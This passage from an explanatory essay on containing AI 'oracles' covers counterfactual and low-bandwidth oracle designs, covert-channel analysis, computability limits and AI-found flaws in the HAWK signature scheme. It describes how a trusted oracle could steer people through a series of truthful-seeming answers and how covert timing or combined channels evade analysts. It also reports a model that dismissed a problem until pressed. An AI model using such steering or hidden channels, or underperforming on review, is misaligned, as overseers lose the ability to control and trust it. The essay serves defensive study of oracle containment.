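That remaining error is a drawback of the design. An oracle rewarded for being right about published predictions would search for a figure that comes true once people read it. For the same company this is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, but publishing it would have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6 and is wrong by 1.8, but has no incentive to influence the profit. The network in the experiment was far too simple to manipulate anybody, so the result illustrates the incentive but doesn't test the design against a capable AI.

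Armstrong and O'Rourke say the design lets the oracle output as much data as people like and answer many questions at once, with the rewards added together. Someone who measured only the channel's capacity would rate it as far more dangerous than a yes/no oracle. That rating would be wrong for an AI that pursues only its reward, because the yes/no oracle in the hospital would do more harm. The rating would be about right if the AI had some other goal, since nothing in the design stops it from writing anything to the people who read its answers.

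The safety of the counterfactual oracle depends on training an AI whose only goal is the reward. One entrant in *Contest*, whose proposal built on the design, conceded that it didn't guarantee this. The automated scorer must also be impossible to manipulate, and people must carry out the hidden cases properly. For example, the oracle can give a useful answer about whether a treatment works only if doctors actually test the treatment after an erasure. They also can't replace the erased answer by asking a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's reply.

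Honest predictions can be dangerous too. Another entrant in *Contest* suggested having the oracle predict the best posts on an AI safety forum, so that researchers could read them early. A reader asked what would happen if some of those posts were written by another AI to manipulate people. An oracle with no bad intent would still reproduce them faithfully. A limit on length would help, since a forecast of one number leaves little room for another AI's message.

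### Steering through a series of answers

Restricting each answer gives less protection when people ask many questions. According to the 2012 paper that considered limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", the rule would only slow the AI down. A stronger claim, based on an informal proof sketch, is that even a yes/no oracle can eventually get people to carry out any plan.

The oracle in the sketch is superintelligent and wants to maximise some quantity. It answers truthfully until people trust it, and meanwhile works out the best procedure for getting what it wants. A procedure is a finite set of instructions, so it can be written as a string of zeros and ones. Yes/no answers to questions like "Is the first bit 1?" can spell out any such string. The oracle therefore works the string into its answers, and people who trust it carry out the procedure without seeing all of it.

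The weak step in the argument is the one from spelling out a plan in short answers to getting someone to carry it out. Readers who don't know a code for the answers can't get a plan from them, so they would have to ask for it bit by bit, and it is hard to see why they would. Someone who wanted a program for seizing power might, but a cap on the total number of answers works against such an accomplice.

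In a more plausible version, nobody has to decode anything. Suppose engineers ask an oracle every month whether they can safely put off a reactor's inspection another month. Each "yes" may be reasonable, and may even be true. Twelve of these answers total only twelve bits, but they leave the reactor uninspected for a year, which nobody would have approved as a single proposal.

This conclusion depends on three assumptions. First, the oracle must have goals that extend beyond the current answer. Second, the engineers must keep following its answers. If they have a 90% chance of following the answer each month, independently of other months, they follow all twelve only 28% of the time. Third, the questions they would ask anyway must allow some sequence of answers that leads to the harmful outcome. The oracle's superintelligence in the sketch matters less than any of these assumptions, because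 a fairly simple AI could learn that answering "yes" to a postponement brings more questions of the same kind.

An oracle doesn't need to be hostile to cause this kind of harm. In the discussion under *Contest*, one reader noted that an oracle concerned with its overall performance would have an incentive to answer the first question in a way that made the second easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule that the oracle's reward must end with each question removes that incentive, if the training works as intended.

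Other replies leave the oracle's aims alone and change how people use it, most obviously by having its answers checked independently. If a check catches a fraction c of wrong answers before anyone acts on them, the expected harm falls to (1 − c) × H. But Kokje and colleagues' results suggest that c will be lowest where the checker and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Checking answers one at a time also doesn't stop the oracle from steering people with answers that are each correct. Somebody has to check the running total as well, for instance by asking how long it has been since the last inspection.

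Keeping decisions reversible limits the harm from a wrong answer. If a doctor withholds a drug on Monday, she can still give it on Tuesday, so a wrong label delays treatment by a day. This works only if people notice that something is wrong. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study saw the result of every decision immediately and could have changed course with any of the 60 patients, but most kept trusting the labels. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and they failed to notice that either. Decisions that are each reversible can also add up to irreversible harm. The engineers could have ended the postponements in any month until a pipe cracked.

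Resetting the AI between questions erases its memory, so it can't keep track of a plan, but it may not need to. The next question will usually describe the current situation, including what people did after the previous answers, and a fresh copy with the same aims can carry on from there. Resetting the AI also doesn't undo its influence on people. In earlier work that Vicente and Matute describe, people who had used a biased AI went on making its errors after they had stopped using it.

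A reset works better if people also write all their questions in advance and ask every one regardless of the answers. The oracle then can't influence what they ask next, and a fresh copy learns nothing about how they reacted to the last reply. This suits a batch of unrelated questions, such as which of a hundred chemical compounds to test, but works badly in a hospital or a reactor, where the next sensible question usually depends on what people did about the last answer.

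## Whether an analyst can foresee what a cleverer sender will do

Resetting an oracle between questions stops it from pursuing a plan only if its designers have thought of every way a plan could survive the reset. Limiting the number of bits it can send also depends on foresight. A capacity bound holds for every sender, however clever, but only over the channels an analyst has listed and the signals the analyst has allowed for. Computer security researchers have been making such lists since the 1970s, and their record suggests what an analyst is likely to miss.

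### How analysts look for channels

In the 1993 US guide, Gligor describes three main methods. The easiest to apply is the shared resource matrix, a table of every operation a program can request from the operating system and every stored value those operations can read or change. Analysts search the table for any value that a program with secret data can change and a program without clearance can read.

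In UNIX, for example, the command for removing a directory fails if there are still files in it. Suppose an unclassified program tries to remove a directory where a secret program keeps its files. The unclassified program can't see the files, but it can tell from the error message that there are some. The secret program can therefore send one bit by creating a file or deleting it. In the matrix, creating a file changes the directory's contents, and trying to remove the directory reads them. Multics didn't have this leak, because it let users remove non-empty directories.

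Information-flow analysis examines a program or its specification line by line. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so information flows from b to a. The statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c" also moves information from v to w, because the new value of w can reveal whether v equaled k. Analysts then try to prove that nothing flows from a secret variable to a less secret one. They get many false alarms. In one analysis that Gligor mentions, there were 68 flows they couldn't prove safe, but only 14 of these caused covert channels. In another, a tool flagged 117 flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were harmless.

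Noninterference analysis looks at what each user of the system can observe. Let w be any sequence of inputs that ends with one from program Y, and let w/X be the same sequence with every input from program X deleted. X does not interfere with Y if

Y(w) = Y(w/X) for every w,

where Y(w) is the output that Y receives at the end. If nothing X has ever done makes a difference to what Y sees, X can't send Y a message. The condition assumes nothing about X's code or intelligence, which makes it very attractive for an untrusted AI.

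All three methods need a description of the system, and their results are only as good as that description. Gligor compared two searches of a version of UNIX, one based on its reference manuals and the other on its source code. The manuals left out about half of the relevant operations for one of the three variables compared, and a third for another. Such omissions can also make a bandwidth estimate wrong, because the estimate depends on the fastest operation available. Source code is a better description, but it doesn't describe the hardware, and one method took two programmer-years to apply to a single system.

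A search produces a list of potential channels, and the analyst must then work out which ones a sender could use. The analyst can soundly rule out some of them, such as a leak that requires a condition the program can never meet, but may rule out others only because no way to exploit them comes to mind. Proctor and Neumann suspected developers of assuming that a channel too hard for them to eliminate must be too hard for an attacker to use, and called this clearly fallacious. The assumption is especially bad when the sender is cleverer than the developers.

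The analyst also has to decide what counts as a signal. According to Gligor, informal analyses usually assume that each signal is a 0 or a 1. A program might send these by using a little or a lot of its turn on the processor, while another program measures the wait. But if the second program can tell sixteen different waits apart, each turn carries four bits, and the analyst's estimate is too low by a factor of four. Similarly, if a yes/no oracle's answer can arrive after any of eight distinguishable delays, the oracle has sixteen possible outputs and can send four bits, although its designers counted only one.

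### Leaks that experts missed

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls learning about covert channels at a meeting at MITRE, where a team was building an experimental secure kernel, the core of an operating system. He had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal version of the military rules on secrecy. At the meeting, the kernel's designer explained that a high-level program could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota, since the low-level program could detect that no space was left.

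Millen's proof remained valid despite the leak. The proof was about a model that covers who may read and write which files but leaves out the quota, and neither program broke the model's rules.

The disk-arm channel was another surprise, and it didn't clearly fit either of the classes that analysts used to organise their searches, storage channels and timing channels. A disk of that period read data by moving an arm across its surface, and the system served waiting requests in whatever order suited the arm's movement. A sender could move the arm to one side by asking for data there. The receiver then asked for two pieces of data, one on each side, and saw which came back first. The receiver needed neither a stored message, as in a storage channel, nor a clock, as in a timing channel, and Millen jokes about which kind it was.

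The classification mattered because the Orange Book required developers of class B2 systems to search only for storage channels. An analyst could have left out a hybrid channel and still met the requirement. Wray (1992) proposed a model of timing channels that included the hybrids, and argued that this method and the shared resource matrix could together find every channel in a computer system. But Proctor and Neumann thought that year that even identifying all the covert channels in a system handling several levels of secrecy was generally infeasible, and noted that formal methods tend to miss timing channels.

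New hardware also creates new places to look for channels. A solid-state drive has no disk arm, but programs that share the drive still compete for the limited number of operations it can perform. *Secret Spilling Drive*, by Juffinger, Rauscher and colleagues, was the first study of timing channels inside ordinary solid-state drives, and it found that this competition can leak what a user is doing.

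In these cases, skilled people with good methods missed leaks in systems that they or their colleagues had designed, and the sender didn't need to be a genius. Nobody can work out from these cases how often analysts miss a channel, because the undiscovered ones can't be counted.

### Channels that leak only together

An analyst may find every part of a channel and still miss the leak. *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* (Browne, 1994) gives a toy example of a system with two secret input bits and three public output bits. At each clock tick, the system reads the inputs and produces random outputs whose probabilities depend on the inputs.

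Whatever the secret is, each output bit is 1 exactly half the time. Any two output bits are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. An analyst who studies the outputs singly or in pairs will therefore correctly find that every channel has zero capacity. The leak is in whether the three bits contain an odd number of 1s:

| Secret bits | Chance that a given output bit is 1 | Chance that the number of 1s is odd |
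|---|---|---|
| 00 | 50% | 79% |
| 01 | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% |
| 11 | 50% | 88% |

To send one bit, a Trojan horse can hold the inputs at either 01 or 11 for ten ticks. The receiver counts how many of the ten outputs have an odd number of 1s and reads six or more as 11. If the two messages are equally likely, the receiver is right about 98% of the time. With an ideal code, the system can leak about 0.29 bits per tick.

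Gligor's guide suggests estimating the combined bandwidth of channels used in parallel by adding their separate bandwidths, which gives zero for Browne's system. The guide also notes that the Orange Book didn't require or recommend that analysts consider combined channels.

Browne separates the question of whether the analyst has found enough channels from the question of how much those channels carry together, since the two are easy to confuse in this example. He imagines one analyst with a long list of channels, some involving two outputs at once but none involving the second of the three outputs, and another with a much shorter list that covers all three. Every channel on both lists has zero capacity, but the shorter list is complete because anyone who watches all its channels sees everything the system reveals.

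He also offers a test for whether the list of channels is complete. If an observer already knows everything they are authorised to know, any variation in the output that they still can't predict must come from the listed channels or from noise. If it doesn't, the list is incomplete. The test requires an accurate model of the whole system, so it can't reveal a leak through a part that the analyst never described.

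An oracle might have one team checking its answers, another its response times and a third its power use. Each team's measurements could look random while the three together carried a message. The teams could still find a safe limit on the information sent by counting every combination of outputs as a possible message. Three outputs with two values each have only eight combinations, so they can't carry more than three bits per tick, however the sender coordinates them. Browne's example shows that studying each output's statistics separately can't prove the outputs harmless, but it doesn't affect this limit.

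### The shortest dangerous message

Counting the possible messages does not show which of them are dangerous. If a low-bandwidth oracle may send any short message, its safety depends on Armstrong and O'Rourke's K, the length of the shortest dangerous message. It is much easier to find an upper bound on K than a lower bound. A single dangerous message of 40 bits proves that K is at most 40. The designers need a lower bound, but if a hundred experts search for a dangerous message of under 20 bits and fail, one may still exist, and the AI may be better at searching than they are.

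An analyst who can read every permitted message may still fail to foresee its effects, as chess illustrates. A player typically has around 30 legal moves, so specifying one takes about five bits. A beginner can list all of a grandmaster's legal moves and understand what each does to the board, yet fail to see which one will lead to the beginner's defeat twenty moves later. The grandmaster wins by better predicting what will follow each move, without needing a secret code or extra bandwidth.

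People who question an oracle have advantages that the beginner lacks. They can stop at any point, and they can ask questions whose consequences end soon after the answer. For example, someone who asks which of two equally safe compounds to test first can work out what will happen in either case. The further the consequences extend, the more the designers' estimate of K depends on how well they can predict events compared with the AI. If the AI writes text, they also have to allow for hidden messages. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* argues that sufficiently capable agents can make such messages practically undetectable.

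### What computability theory rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that an analyst can't solve this problem even in principle. Its argument is based on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for all programs and inputs.

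Suppose somebody had written a program Harm(R, D) that always decides correctly whether program R, given input D, will harm people. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program that follows two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. If T finishes, do something that harms people.

T can't affect the outside world by itself, so the new program does harm exactly when T finishes. Harm could then decide whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm can't exist.

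The proof is correct, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single checker that works for every possible program, while the makers of an oracle need to check only one program. Many programs obviously finish, and engineers have proved useful properties of many more. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence can't be restricted in that way and still help with problems like epidemics and climate change, because it has to run arbitrary programs and take the state of the world as its input.

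The theorem also applies only to a checker that must approve every harmless program and block every harmful one. A checker could instead block every program it can't prove harmless. It would sometimes block a harmless program, but if its proofs were sound it would never approve a harmful one. Time limits also help, because if a controller stops T after a million steps, anyone can find out whether T finishes in time by running it for that many steps. It is harder to know which outputs harm people, and the proof avoids that problem by assuming a step that plainly harms them.

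*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) restates the argument using Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result. Under this theorem, no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how programs are written, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the same theorem to argue that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They add that developers could still build provably aligned AIs from operations already proved safe, so they recommend making alignment part of an AI's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards.

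A low-bandwidth oracle already applies this idea to its output. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI will only ever answer "yes" or "no". But the designers can connect the AI to a separate circuit with just two output states, and then they need to prove the limit only for the circuit. The computability argument therefore doesn't defeat the design. However, the proof doesn't cover what people will do after a "yes", so the estimate of K is still missing.

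### A design that experts had reviewed for two years

Cryptography offers more direct evidence about human foresight. Researchers publish a complete description of a system and invite everyone to break it. A system's strength is the amount of work the easiest possible attack requires, which is a minimum like K. Failed attacks build confidence in a system but don't prove that no easier attack exists.

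HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would remain secure against quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The researcher who worked with the model wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped it organise the project.

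HAWK hides a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, by transforming it. Its security depends on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices have the same shape. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but nobody had shown that HAWK's lattice had one an attacker could find until the model found one. This reduces finding a key of size n to finding shortest vectors in lattices of only n/2 + 1 dimensions (Straznickas and Weis, 2026, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*).

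For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to find the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The versions intended for real use remained impractical to attack, but restoring their original strength would have required doubling the key size, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

Several people closest to HAWK thought the result was less surprising than it sounds. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

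This makes HAWK weak evidence that an AI will have ideas beyond human understanding. It is better evidence that experts can have a full description of a system and all the pieces of an attack and still not put them together in two years. An oracle's designers may get less outside help than HAWK's did, because few outsiders will spend years looking for dangerous short answers. A proposed answer is also harder to test than an attack on a signature scheme, which can be checked by seeing whether it recovers the key.

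Anthropic's other main result suggests that some designs resist a clever attacker better. The same model attacked a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher, with 7 of its 10 rounds. It improved on the best earlier attack by a factor of 200 to 800, but the improved attack is still far from practical. Researchers have studied AES for over two decades, whereas HAWK was a recent design that its makers had deliberately pushed towards maximum efficiency. Ducas says they went "one step too far". An oracle's designers are similarly tempted whenever a slightly longer answer list would make it more useful.

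### Simpler channels and AI reviewers

One response is to build a channel so simple that an analyst can describe all of it. Proctor and Neumann discuss a system with a separate computer for each level of secrecy, with no shared hardware or wires between them. This system has no covert channels, because a program at one level cannot affect anything that a program at another level can observe. People carry data between the computers by hand, which is slow and inconvenient, and Proctor and Neumann warn that complicated procedures could lead to frequent accidental leaks.

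An oracle can't be cut off completely, but its output could be two lamps behind a shielded wall. A separate circuit would light exactly one of them at a fixed time, however quickly the AI had finished. If the shielding worked and the circuit never failed, the analyst could be sure that each question produced one of two outcomes. Browne similarly recommended choosing architectures that are easy to analyse completely, rather than trying to analyse every kind of system. The approach deals well with disk quotas, response times and combined channels, but it can't make the people who see the lamps easier to analyse.

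An analyst can also use AI. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes an example that again involves HAWK. In June 2026, a month before Anthropic's announcement, four human researchers published what they conjectured was an even more powerful attack, which relied on four unproved assumptions. With the help of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Saarinen spent about two days turning the attack into a working program and testing it. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of size 8, and in none of 51 attempts at size 16. It failed because a quantity that the attack needed to grow slowly rose about 360-fold when the size doubled. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, later wrote that "humans can make mistakes" and that AI had outpaced them.

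AI can help an analyst reject false alarms as well as find real flaws. Saarinen argues that AI can't find bugs that aren't there, so a thorough search ought to leave a design more secure. Reviewers also have the advantage of being able to study an oracle's output channel before anyone switches the oracle on. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* expresses doubt that better monitors would restore the balance once agents are communicating, but this kind of review happens before then.

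If an AI reviewer reports a flaw, people can often check it, as they could with HAWK by running the attack. If it reports no flaw, they have to trust that it was able to find one and tried. In Anthropic's work on AES, the model at first said that there was nothing easy to find and wouldn't seriously attempt the problem until a researcher pressed it. During the work on HAWK, one copy of the model dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. Neither copy had any apparent reason to hide a flaw, but a reviewer with the same aims as a hostile oracle would.

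Saarinen has models from different companies check one another, which makes it less likely that they all overlook the same thing. But unlike a signature scheme, which stays the same while people review it, K depends on the question, the readers and what they already intend to do. Reviewers who had cleared an answer list for one decision would have to start again for the next.
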